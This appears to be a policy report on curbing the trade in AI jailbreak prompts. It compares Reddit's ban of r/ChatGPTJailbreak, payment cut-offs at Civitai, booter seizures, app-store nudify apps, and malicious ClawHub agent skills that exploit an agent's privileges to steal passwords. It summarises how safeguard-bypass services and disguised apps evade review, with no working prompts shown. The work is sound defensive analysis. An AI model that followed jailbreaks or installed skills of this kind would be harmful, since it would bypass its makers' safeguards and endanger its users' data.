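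Only one of the 14 services is known to have used Poe in this way, and there is no evidence of how many sales it gained by doing so. Sellers can also look legitimate by using other mainstream services. Three of the 14 ran their shops on established cryptocurrency payment systems, and another used an ordinary web-hosting company. Removing every demonstration from a platform would therefore not stop sellers from looking legitimate, but it would take very little effort. The demonstration on Poe had the same name as the service in the underground advertisements, so anyone at the company who had seen an advertisement could have found the demonstration with a single search.

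## Removal, payment cut-offs and where users go next

When a platform leaves a harmful listing up, other companies can sometimes remove it or close the whole site. A marketplace needs a payment processor to take card payments. Any website needs a host and a domain name, and most rely on search engines for visitors. Reddit can shut down any community it hosts.

| Company | What it can see | What has led it to act | What the site can do about it |
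|---|---|---|---|
| Payment processor | The merchant, the payments, the site's public pages | Its own rules on adult content | Find another processor |
| Model maker | Requests to its models and the accounts behind them | Signs of misuse in its own records | Ask for the account back, or switch models |
| Web host or domain registrar | The customer's account and, for a host, the files on its servers | Police requests and court orders | Contest the order, or move |
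| Search engine | Public pages | Government removal requests | Ask for the page back; people can still visit it directly |
| Larger platform, such as Reddit | Posts, members, complaints | User reports, automated flags, journalists' questions | Appeal to the platform's own staff |

A payment processor that objects to 50 prompts in a catalogue of 300,000 can't delete them, whereas a model maker can refuse a single request and Reddit can delete a single post. The processor can threaten to stop handling the site's payments, and the site will then probably delete many more than 50 prompts to be safe. A web host can also threaten to drop the site, though hosts are usually easier to replace. The cloud company OctoML stopped working with Civitai in December 2023 after reports that users might be generating child sexual abuse images, and Civitai kept operating without it.

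### The closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

On 18 December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, where more than 229,000 members shared ways around AI safeguards. PiunikaWeb reported the ban within hours and cited a user who said Reddit had given no warning. Visitors found only a notice that the community had violated Rule 8.

Reddit's Rule 8 prohibits breaking the site or interfering with its normal use, which fits hackers and spammers better than people who post prompts for another company's chatbot. When Reddit clarified the rule in 2026, it covered unregistered bots, unauthorised scraping, apps that keep deleted posts, and automatically created accounts. It did not mention jailbreaks, and it said the spirit of the rule had not changed.

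The other possible reason for the ban is a set of deepfake images. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that the magazine WIRED found a Reddit thread where people swapped prompts for getting Google's Gemini to alter photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis. One user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for the sari to be replaced with a bikini, and another user supplied the altered image. After WIRED alerted Reddit, its safety team removed both the request and the image. A spokesperson said that Reddit prohibits non-consensual intimate media and had banned the community where the thread appeared. Mwende doesn't name the community, but the subject and the timing match r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

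The spokesperson did not say that WIRED's questions had caused the ban. The questions may even have come after the ban, since Mwende's article appeared six days later. If the images were the reason, Reddit could have cited a more obvious rule. PiunikaWeb mentions another theory, that jailbreak prompts might interfere with Reddit's data deals with companies like OpenAI, but gives no evidence.

Press attention is still a plausible cause, because Reddit has acted under pressure before. The Week's *Deepfakes* reports that Reddit's deepfakes community had more than 91,000 subscribers when Reddit closed it in 2018, and that Twitter, Gfycat and Pornhub had already announced their own bans.

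Reddit rarely bans communities for reasons other than spam or a lack of moderation. According to its figures for July to December 2025, 76.7% of community bans were for spam, and 98.4% of the rest were largely for a lack of moderation. All other reasons accounted for about 0.4% of bans, or one in 270. Reddit either counted the r/ChatGPTJailbreak ban in that small group or recorded it as spam or a lack of moderation.

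Reddit could have removed individual posts instead. Its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)* describes software that finds likely violations, removes the clearest ones and sends the others to staff. It is not publicly known whether Reddit tried this on r/ChatGPTJailbreak first.

There is little evidence on where members went. On the day of the ban, PiunikaWeb reported that former members were filling up Discord servers and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. Those were early impressions, and nobody seems to have counted how many people moved. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), a study of earlier bans, does not treat mentions of another platform as proof that particular users moved there. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) notes that when Reddit bans single communities, few people usually leave the site, and most carry on in other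 parts of it. Most of the 229,000 members probably never joined a jailbreak server on Discord, and many may have stopped reading the community long before it closed.

### Card payments at PromptBase and Civitai

PromptBase names Stripe, one of the largest payment processors, as a reason for its ban on explicit prompts. The ban covers any prompt that "may produce" nudity, sexual themes or anything unsuitable for a general audience, which includes much lawful material. PromptBase says it errs on the side of caution because AI is so new, and doesn't say that Stripe ever complained. A processor can therefore influence what a marketplace sells without looking at any prompts. PromptBase takes the risk if it gives way to a seller who disputes a refusal.

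In spring 2025, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed the changes to pressure from payment processors.

Civitai lost card payments despite the changes. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users on 20 May that its processor would stop service that Friday. The processor then stopped a day early, without warning. Users could no longer buy Buzz or start or renew a membership by card. Civitai promised cryptocurrency and bank payments within a week, and card payments again the next month.

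On 22 May, the day the processor left, Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applied this to private individuals as well as celebrities, and to innocent images as well as sexual ones. The company said it had to finish the removal that week to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". Civitai already knew it was losing its old processor, so it banned real people to win a new one. It also cited new AI rules in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

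Civitai (2025) announced on 13 October that it had made Civitai Green, its version for work-safe content, a separate platform with its own Buzz and card payments. Explicit images stayed on the main site, where users had to pay for them with a different kind of Buzz. The main site was still live in July 2026. The processors had changed what Civitai hosted and how people paid, but they had not closed it or removed explicit content in general.

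Many of the banned models also survived. Civitai had told uploaders that they could still access their files for a short time, and users organised on Discord to copy models before they disappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* had counted 33,804 add-on models of real people on Civitai, so the copies on Hugging Face equal about 15% of that number.

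That percentage covers only one destination. Many Civitai users moved their models to another site, Tensor.Art. By July 2025, Tensor.Art had announced its own limits on depicting celebrities, again because of payment processors. Nobody can count the copies saved on people's own computers, which payment processors can't affect.

### What model makers can do about intermediaries

A model maker can cut off a platform that runs on its models, because the platform has an account with it. It has no such control over a site that only lists text, unless the site chooses to enforce the model maker's rules, as PromptBase does. A previously acceptable PromptBase listing could become unacceptable if Google or OpenAI changed a policy.

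Most publicly reported enforcement is against users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes bans on a group of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. The accounts translated and wrote posts, some of which seem to have gone to other accounts on X and Telegram. OpenAI also banned a scam operation that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The operation used both manually typed prompts and an automated chatbot. Such bans work regardless of where users got their prompts, but they leave the prompts online for others to use.

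Banning an intermediary's account cuts off all its customers at once, but it is hard to stop the intermediary from coming back under another name. Identity checks on business customers would help the model maker identify the reseller, though not the reseller's customers. They would do little against someone using stolen accounts, because the real owners would already have passed the checks.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it later named Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that the group had used stolen customer credentials to access OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, and had resold the access with tools for bypassing the safeguards. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, which had an immediate effect. In February 2025 the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. An American civil judgment may be hard to enforce against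 people in those places.

People promote jailbreaks on X, which also offers its own chatbot, Grok. PiunikaWeb reported that X's terms from 15 January 2026 would forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls, and that users who broke this rule could lose their accounts. It is less clear whether those terms cover a post advertising a jailbreak for a rival's model.

### What earlier closures achieved

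The most detailed evidence on closing illicit services comes from "booters", websites that let customers knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and the customer needs almost no skill. The FBI seized 15 booters in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that attack traffic fell only temporarily and that one booter quickly reopened at a new address.

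Police in several countries tried again on a larger scale. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the results through web traffic, attack records and the sellers' chat channels.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time until they came back | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Fall in attacks worldwide | 20% to 40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear effect |

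The December seizures took down half of the booters then operating, and 23 never returned. Those that did return got 80% to 90% less traffic than the seized sites had. But attacks recovered. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures, and new small ones appeared. Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had already come back once.

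Even the six-week drop may overstate the effect of the police seizures, because attacks often fall around Christmas. Two of the four datasets showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there had been no seizures.

The study also reports that after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, revenue dropped significantly and the sellers switched to cryptocurrency. Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and booters have almost vanished from search results. An earlier campaign by the agency may have been the best value. It spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while those elsewhere kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the advertisements did.

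Darknet markets, hidden websites where people sell drugs and other illegal goods, give cruder evidence of where users go. When police seized AlphaBay in 2017, many users moved to a rival called Hansa, not knowing that Dutch police were already monitoring its server. British police also took advantage of users' habit of moving to other sites, by setting up fake booter sites that warned anyone who registered. These sites drew about 7,000 visits in the two months around the December 2022 booter seizures.

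Reddit's own bans seem to have worked much better, at least on Reddit. In 2015 it closed five communities for harassment, including FatPeopleHate. Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported in 2017 that more members of FatPeopleHate and CoonTown, another banned group, left Reddit than expected, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Users tried to open replacement communities, but *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) concludes from the research that these attempts failed.

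Some members moved to Voat, a similar site with looser rules. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compared FatPeopleHate with GreatAwakening, a conspiracy community that Reddit banned later. Most of the active FatPeopleHate members who moved were less active on Voat than on Reddit. GreatAwakening rebuilt itself more successfully, mainly because a few "zealots" became more active after the move.

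### What a prompt site loses when it closes

A booter sells the use of its servers, so when police seize it, customers can't attack anyone until they find another. The same goes for a chatbot with a built-in jailbreak, but people who copied prompts from a site that only lists them still have those prompts after the site is taken down.

The closest precedent for r/ChatGPTJailbreak may be a section of Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum. The section was the main place to discuss booters until Hack Forums closed it in October 2016. Booter customers scattered to Discord and Telegram channels, each promoting its own service, and no new central community formed.

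Losing a central community matters most to newcomers, who rely on it to find prompts that work. Research on a milder measure supports this. Reddit can "quarantine" a community, which removes it from search results and the front page. According to *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, quarantines greatly reduced the number of people joining but had little effect on existing members. Closing a jailbreak community should likewise deter many casual users, while its experts regroup elsewhere. The people who kept revising jailbreaks for months in 2023 were few enough to regroup on a single Discord server.

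The fall in hate speech on Reddit is a poor guide to what a jailbreak ban can do. Reddit wanted to prevent the slurs themselves, whereas people who stop posting jailbreaks there can still use them on a chatbot. Visits to a closed site don't reliably measure a ban's effect either, because attacks recovered even though the booters lost most of their traffic.

Model makers could measure the effect properly. OpenAI, for instance, could compare the number of harmful answers its filters caught in the months before and after 18 December 2025. It would need to count all harmful answers caught, not just those produced with known public prompts, because a fall in the use of those prompts might only mean that people had switched to private ones. No company seems to have published such a comparison.

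Closure also makes jailbreaks harder for defenders to find. When Reddit bans a community, its old posts disappear too. Researchers have built and tested detectors on jailbreaks collected partly from Reddit, and collecting them from invitation-only chat groups would be much harder.

### Private decisions and lawful speech

A business that loses its payment processor may never learn why. WishTender, a gift site that many online sex workers used, blamed an "unexpected policy change" at Stripe when Stripe cut it off. 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes* notes that the announcement did not say what had changed. WishTender's remedy was to find another processor.

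The rules can also fail to protect the people who most need it. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe refused adult businesses while handling payments for sites, including Civitai, that people used to make sexual images of others without their consent. A ban on adult businesses excludes consenting performers but still allows a general image site whose users make such images of people who haven't consented.

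Civitai's later ban, by contrast, was too broad and covered even a harmless portrait model of someone who had agreed to it. When Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, it removed safety testers' work along with everything else there.

Private companies can also get material removed more easily than governments can. In the second half of 2025, Reddit took no action on 79.9% of removal requests from governments and law enforcement, for reasons such as incomplete or overly broad requests. Civitai had less than a week to meet its prospective payment partners' condition or go without them.

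Defenders of the cut-offs can reply that a business may choose its customers, and that the people in the images had no say either. Slower methods had also failed to protect those people. Civitai banned paid requests involving real people in August 2024 but still hosted models of them nine months later. It announced the models' removal within days of losing its payment processor. Civil liberties groups also acknowledge the harm. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told WIRED that "abusively sexualised images" were among the main risks of AI image tools.

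This reply is strong for sexual images of real people, where delay means more victims and the rule is fairly easy to state. It is weaker for jailbreak prompts, which testers and novelists want as well as criminals. Companies could at least name the rule, identify the offending items and allow time for an appeal before closing a whole site or community. Advance notice does give users time to copy material, as Civitai's users did with its models. This matters much less for prompts, which anyone could have copied the day they were posted. Reddit could have quarantined r/ChatGPTJailbreak while it heard from the moderators, and given researchers a copy of the posts before deleting them.

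## What app stores do and how far it carries over

Reddit and the payment companies can make a jailbreak prompt harder to find or sell, but they can't stop someone who has a copy from using it. Apple has more power over iPhone apps because it controls both the store that distributes them and the phone that runs them. Prompt platforms can borrow many of Apple's methods for running a store, but few of these platforms control the AI models that run the prompts.

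### The shop and the phone

Developers who want to publish in Apple's store must first join a programme under their legal names, for $99 a year. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* state that experts review every app and that Apple scans each one for malware. Developers must give reviewers a working login, turn on the app's servers and explain any feature that isn't obvious. The rules forbid hidden features, and developers who try to trick the reviewers can lose the app and their account.

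Apple requires apps that carry user-made content to have a filter for objectionable material, a way to report it, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. Google also requires in-app tools for reporting and blocking users and content. These rules therefore already apply to some prompt platforms. A companion-chat service that wants an iPhone app, for example, has to meet Apple's requirements, whatever it does on its website.

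Code signing lets a phone enforce an app store's decisions. A digital signature lets the phone check who published an app and whether anyone has altered it since. iPhones won't run apps without a signature that Apple recognises, so a rejected developer can't simply hand out the file. Android has traditionally let owners install apps from outside the store. Apple and Google can also disable software that is already on people's phones, a power they use mainly against malware.

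In the European Union, developers can distribute iPhone apps through other marketplaces, but Apple still checks each app, in a process it calls notarization. This separates the rules that depend on running the App Store from those that depend on controlling the iPhone. In the April 2026 edition of Apple's guidelines, the ban on hidden features covered notarized apps, while the ban on pornography and the main rule on user content did not. In October, Apple extended its ban on apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation to the other marketplaces, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026). In its guidelines, Apple also tells developers who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet", which is where most prompt platforms operate.

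### Fake nude apps in both stores

Apple and Google both prohibit apps that undress people in photos. Such apps are a good test of the app store model because they are easy to check for. A tester can upload a picture of an invented person and ask the app to remove the clothes.

In January 2026, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reported the year's first large count of nudify apps. The group followed it with *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) in October. In June, Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* described tests by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown. In November, 林's *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (2026) reported that the research group AI Forensics had traced a network of disguised apps.

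| 2026 | How the testers found the apps | Apps that could make the images | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Searches such as "nudify", plus a list from CNBC | 55 on Google Play, 47 in Apple's store | Google 31, Apple 28 |
| April | Top ten results for seven search terms | 20 of 49 on Google Play, 18 of 46 in Apple's store | Google 7, Apple 15 |
| June | A collection of 155 face-swap apps | 109 across both stores | 43 across both stores |
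| October | First 15 results for 14 search terms, on accounts for a 13-year-old | 135 across both stores | Some, with no total given |
| November | Web settings shared by one network | 27 on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store still listed on 11 September | Apple 19; Google had already removed most |

The rows use different definitions. The Tech Transparency Project counted apps that showed a woman in a bikini or naked, and it counted some apps based on their advertised templates because the feature cost money to try. The June figure is stricter, since the researchers tested all 155 apps by hand for fake nudes. Another 16 refused some attempts but not others. The remaining 30 apparently never produced one, so developers can make a face-swap app refuse.

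According to the analytics firm AppMagic, the January apps had earned $117 million and the October apps $3.9 billion, but these totals cover everything the apps sold. The October searches included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which would have brought in large general-purpose apps whose customers mostly wanted something else. At a commission of up to 30%, the stores' share would be at most $35 million of the first total and $1.2 billion of the second, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of that came from making undressed images of people. The stores also sold advertising. In three of the April searches in Apple's store, the first result was an advertisement for an app that could make such images.

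Reports by outsiders improved individual apps. When the Tech Transparency Project retested three of its January apps in the spring, they no longer produced nudes but still produced bikini pictures. By October both stores had also blocked searches for "nudify" and "undress". But new searches kept finding new apps. The October test covered at most 210 results per account, which one person could check in under seven working days at 15 minutes each. Companies of this size could run such a test every week, so the failure seems due more to a lack of effort than to a limit of the method.

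Age ratings failed for a different reason. Both stores base them on what developers declare, and 31 of the April apps were rated suitable for minors. The October test accounts could download dozens of the apps even with parental controls on. After Apple and Google removed some of them from their stores, the copies on the test phones kept working because the companies had not used their control over the phones to disable them.

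### Apps that change after approval

A reviewer can only judge what an app does during the review. AI Forensics found 444 records of apps in the disguised network, not all on sale at once, and many posed as pet-portrait makers, language tutors or workout coaches. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes WIRED's account of how the disguise worked. When installed, the app contacted its developer's server, and the reply determined whether the user saw the ordinary version or the explicit one. Arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms seemed to be one trigger for the explicit version. Reviewers who opened the app normally would have seen the ordinary version, such as a pet-portrait maker.

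Apple told WIRED that the apps had complied with the rules at review and that the developers had changed the web content afterwards. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week.

By then Apple had tightened its rules. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) dates the change to 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment on the project's latest findings. Apps with user content must now prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. According to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026), a new rule also covers apps that hide their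 purpose during review and reveal a harmful feature later. Their developers can lose their accounts as well as their apps.

Tsai objects that the old guidelines already prohibited all this, and that stricter wording doesn't help reviewers detect a switch they can't see. Tsai seems right about detection, but the new rule may still matter for punishment if developers mind losing an account. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple closed 193,000 developer accounts last year, so Apple is willing to close them. But a network that publishes dozens of disguised apps a week may treat a lost account as an ordinary business expense.

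Expulsion is a much stronger threat to a company with a reputation to protect. Earlier in 2026 Apple warned xAI that it would remove the Grok app unless xAI dealt with sexual deepfakes. According to IT之家, Apple approved the app's update only after xAI added safeguards. By April the Tech Transparency Project found that Grok's own app refused to undress women, but another developer's app, which sent its pictures to xAI for processing, complied. The developer said it hadn't known that Grok could produce such images, and tightened its settings.

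The stores have also acted faster under outside pressure than through their own reviews. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts (InternetUA, *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей*, 2026).

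### When one company owns the store and the model

OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024 with many of the same controls. Creators of custom chatbots had to verify a name or a website before publishing to the public. OpenAI checked submissions with software and human reviewers, and users could report a chatbot. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that the launch rules included bans on chatbots meant for romantic companionship or regulated activities, and on names that contained profanity or glorified graphic violence.

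The rules were easy to break. The same paper describes a search for "girlfriend" that returned several chatbots tagged with that word. In March 2024 TechCrunch reported that spam was filling the store. Its reporter found chatbots that were advertised as able to get essays past AI detectors, impersonated celebrities, or offered art in the style of Disney and Marvel. A few relied on a famous jailbreak, and the ones the reporter tried swore more freely than ordinary ChatGPT but still refused dangerous requests.

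The jailbreak chatbots had got past the store's review but still had to get past the model, which OpenAI also controls. An independent site has no second defence of its own. OpenAI can also test a submission on the model that will run it, which removes one of the biggest weaknesses of testing at a marketplace like PromptBase.

In 2025 David Rodriguez and colleagues measured compliance more systematically. They collected 782 custom chatbots in three categories (romance, cybersecurity and academic work) and used software to write test requests tailored to each one. A language model then judged the answers against OpenAI's policies. About 59% of the chatbots showed signs of breaking those policies. They chose categories where violations were likely, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate for the whole store. Popular chatbots were no more compliant than obscure ones.

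Rodriguez and colleagues also found that most violations came from the underlying model rather than from what the creators had added. If ordinary ChatGPT will write a student's essay, a chatbot for students will too, and rejecting that chatbot changes very little. OpenAI would do better to address such violations by changing the model than by reviewing listings.

Shared ownership also doesn't extend to outside services that a chatbot uses. Creators can connect their chatbots to these services through a feature called Actions. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) notes that OpenAI required a privacy policy for each Action but none for the chatbot as a whole, and that the chatbot's page didn't tell users which Actions it contained. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) checked the privacy policies for 109 outside web domains, of which 92 could be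 opened. OpenAI didn't review what the policy links led to, and one led to a placeholder address that any automatic check would have caught.

In December 2025 OpenAI began accepting submissions for a separate directory of apps that run inside ChatGPT. Those apps rely on developers' own servers, so a developer can change what the server sends after OpenAI has approved the app. Apple had the same problem with the disguised network.

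The rules themselves rarely distinguish one chatbot store from another. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) compared several stores and found that all had terms of service, but some, including FlowGPT and Character.AI, had only simple guidelines for creators. OpenAI's guidelines were detailed, but the "girlfriend" chatbots still appeared in its store.

### Skills that attack the person who installs them

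Agent skills are the closest thing to an app on a prompt platform. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that an agent loads a skill's instructions and may then run the skill's scripts or use other tools with the agent's own privileges. If the agent can read its owner's files and passwords, a malicious skill can too.

ClawHub is the main registry of skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. At first, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there. On 1 February the security firm Koi Security disclosed that attackers had taken advantage of this. It had audited 2,857 skills and judged 341 (12%) malicious. Many of these installed programs that steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

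Later counts vary, partly because they measure different things. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a scan by the security company Bitdefender that found at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%. It also mentions a total of 1,184, with no clear denominator. *SoK* (2026) gives a malicious rate of 36.8%, three times Koi's. That is also the share of skills in which another firm, Snyk, found a security flaw of any kind (1,467 of 3,984, drawn from ClawHub and a second registry). Snyk confirmed only 76 of those skills, or 2%, as malicious. A skill that stores a password carelessly has a flaw, but its author may have meant no harm.

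A handful of accounts produced most of the malicious skills, so even the lower rates are a poor guide to the typical author. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that researchers attributed the 1,184 skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had contributed 569 of them. Of the 703, 86% contained instructions for the user or agent to install something else first, supposedly because the skill needed it.

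A limit on new accounts would have made the campaign much harder. If ClawHub had limited each new account to five skills until someone reviewed its work, twelve accounts could have published only 60, and the attackers would have needed 237 accounts to publish all 1,184. They could have registered that many for free, since no skill marketplace tied accounts to a verified identity as of April. Limiting new accounts and verifying identities therefore work much better together than either does alone.

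### Scanning and signing a skill

ClawHub began without automated scanning or signing. It has since added scanners and shows summaries of their results beside each skill's version history, downloads and stars. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three of these checks: VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs; an analysis of the code; and SkillSpector, a scanner for agent skills.

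*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) analysed three snapshots of the registry and found that its three scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills that all of them had covered (23,702 of 61,990). Some disagreement is expected, since an antivirus program looks for known malware and may find nothing wrong with a page of English instructions. But a registry that blocked everything any scanner flagged would lose more than a third of its catalogue.

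Individual scanners also miss many malicious skills. In MalSkillBench's full test, which included many malicious skills beyond the 703 from ClawHub, Snyk's scanner caught 29% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged roughly one harmless skill in 50. Of the skills it flagged, 93% were malicious, partly because about half the skills in the test were malicious. On a registry of 10,000 skills where 2% are malicious, a scanner with the same rates would catch about 57 of the 200 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 200 harmless ones.

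Checking what a skill is allowed to do doesn't narrow the search much either, because useful skills also need access to sensitive functions, such as files, the network or stored credentials. Xiong and Zhang found signs of such access in 85% of the skills they could read.

Human review would be expensive but possible. The number of visible skills nearly doubled in 91 days. If that meant about 31,000 new skills, the registry was gaining about 340 a day. Spending half an hour on each would take 170 hours a day, or about 21 full-time staff, and the registry doesn't charge for publishing. Reviewers could sensibly start with the most popular skills, since the top tenth accounted for 47% of downloads. Attackers had inflated their download counts to look trustworthy, so their skills would have been among the first reviewed.

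Other users don't provide much of a check. Some 78% of the skills had no stars and no comments at all.

A publisher's signature would show only that nobody had changed a skill since its publisher released it, but a second signature from the registry could show that the skill had passed review. The attackers in February published under their own accounts, so a publisher's signature would only have proved that the malware came from them. Signing would help more if the agent refused any skill the registry hadn't approved, as an iPhone refuses unsigned apps.

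### Skills that harm someone else

These counts cover only skills that attack the person who installs them. A skill can also do what its installer wants and harm other people. For example, a skill that sends fake bank messages to a list of phone numbers would probably pass a scanner that looks for password theft and hidden downloads, because it steals nothing from its user, contains no malware and needs no disguise. Koi's 12% therefore can't be used to estimate how many skills help people commit crimes.

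App-store controls work less well against this second kind of skill, because the user wants what the skill does. Someone whose passwords were stolen by a skill will complain and leave a bad review, but someone who used a skill to commit fraud will give it five stars or say nothing. A check that refuses unapproved skills also works only if the user leaves it on, and a user who wants a banned skill can remove the check because OpenClaw's code is public. Apple can enforce rules that some of its customers would like to break because iPhone owners can't easily remove its checks.

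A registry's reviewers may still spot a fraud skill that a malware scanner would miss, because its publisher, like the seller of a jailbreak prompt, has to describe what is on offer. Ambiguous skills are harder to judge. Security staff and intruders can both use a skill that searches a company's network for weaknesses, and refusing to list it would deprive defenders of a useful tool. The company whose model the agent runs on can judge such cases better, because it can see which network the user is searching and what the user asks for next. If the agent runs on a downloaded model, no company can see this.

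### Control by control

The model is the closest equivalent to the phone in the prompt trade. Whoever runs the model can block a known jailbreak wherever the user found it, much as a phone can block an unsigned app. But an app needs approval before it runs, and model makers couldn't require the same of prompts without rejecting almost everything people type. Chatbots instead accept any text they don't recognise as harmful.

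| Control | Independent prompt site | Store and model under one owner | Once someone has copied the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | Carries over, and works best with limits on new accounts | Also lets the owner link a creator to the use of the chatbot | The person using it may be unknown to the site |
| Review before listing | Carries over, but the site must guess which model buyers will use | The owner can test on the model that will run it | No effect on copies or altered versions |
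| Rules on user content | Filters, reports, blocking and contact details all carry over | The owner can apply them to conversations too | Only the model maker's rules apply |
| Code signing | Useful for skills, if the agent checks signatures | The owner can run only approved standing prompts | Fails, because chatbots accept unsigned text |
| Ratings | Carry over, but a high score for a jailbreak may mean that it works | The owner can compare ratings with actual use | No effect |
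| Commission | Carries over where prompts are for sale, and can pay for review | Subscriptions can pay for review instead | Nobody pays, so there is nothing to withhold |
| Removal and expulsion | Stop new visitors from getting the prompt there | Also stop the chatbot for everyone | Copies keep working |
| Switching off after installation | Possible only if the site runs the prompt or the agent checks for recalls | The owner can do it at once | Fails, unless the model maker blocks the prompt |

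An independent site could adopt most of the measures in the second column without anyone's permission. Limits on new accounts are probably the best place to start, because they cost little and give reviewers fewer listings to check. A site could also use outside testers and search its own catalogue every week for banned content, using the words a customer would use. Apple and Google had far more money and control, but researchers still found the apps first by searching for them.

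## What markets for software exploits teach about jailbreaks

Someone who sells a jailbreak sells knowledge of a weakness in another company's product, whereas app stores distribute finished products. People have traded knowledge of weaknesses in ordinary software for decades. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the program's maker hasn't fixed and may not know about.

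### Three buyers for one flaw

Someone who finds a serious flaw in the iPhone can report it to Apple for a bounty, sell it to criminals, or sell it to a broker whose government customers want it to stay unfixed. Reporting usually means coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes the details later on agreed terms.

The table gives some example prices. The bounty figures come from Apple, the contest and broker figures from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, and the criminal average from Kaspersky's *half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* (2024).

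| Outlet | What the seller has | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's bounty | An attack as sophisticated as commercial spyware | Up to $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |
| Pwn2Own, a contest that reports flaws to makers | Full control of an iPhone or Pixel | $250,000 in 2023 |
| Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates | Full control of an iPhone without the owner clicking anything | $5 million to $7 million |
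| Crowdfense | A way into a Cisco or Fortinet firewall | $100,000 |
| Criminal forums and Telegram channels | A way to run code on someone else's machine | $100,000 on average in 2023–24 |

Most finders earn far less than the top prices. Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. The think tank RAND reported in 2017 that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000 (quoted in blkstone, 2017, *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*). At the time, criminals paid $30,000 to $50,000 for an exploit of Flash, a browser plug-in.

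Secrecy explains much of the gap between what brokers and contests pay. A broker's customer gets an attack that the target can't yet patch, while a flaw reported through Pwn2Own soon loses most of its value for an attacker. TrendAI estimates that Crowdfense pays 20 to 40 times the contest prize for phone exploits, but only two to five times for home router exploits. These ratios are rough because TrendAI runs the contest and a prize isn't quite the same as a purchase price.

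Exclusivity raises the price too, because each extra customer makes it more likely that a victim will notice the attack and report it. But a buyer can't check whether the seller has kept a copy or sold it to someone else. The seller also takes a risk, since a buyer who sees the exploit before paying may use it without paying.

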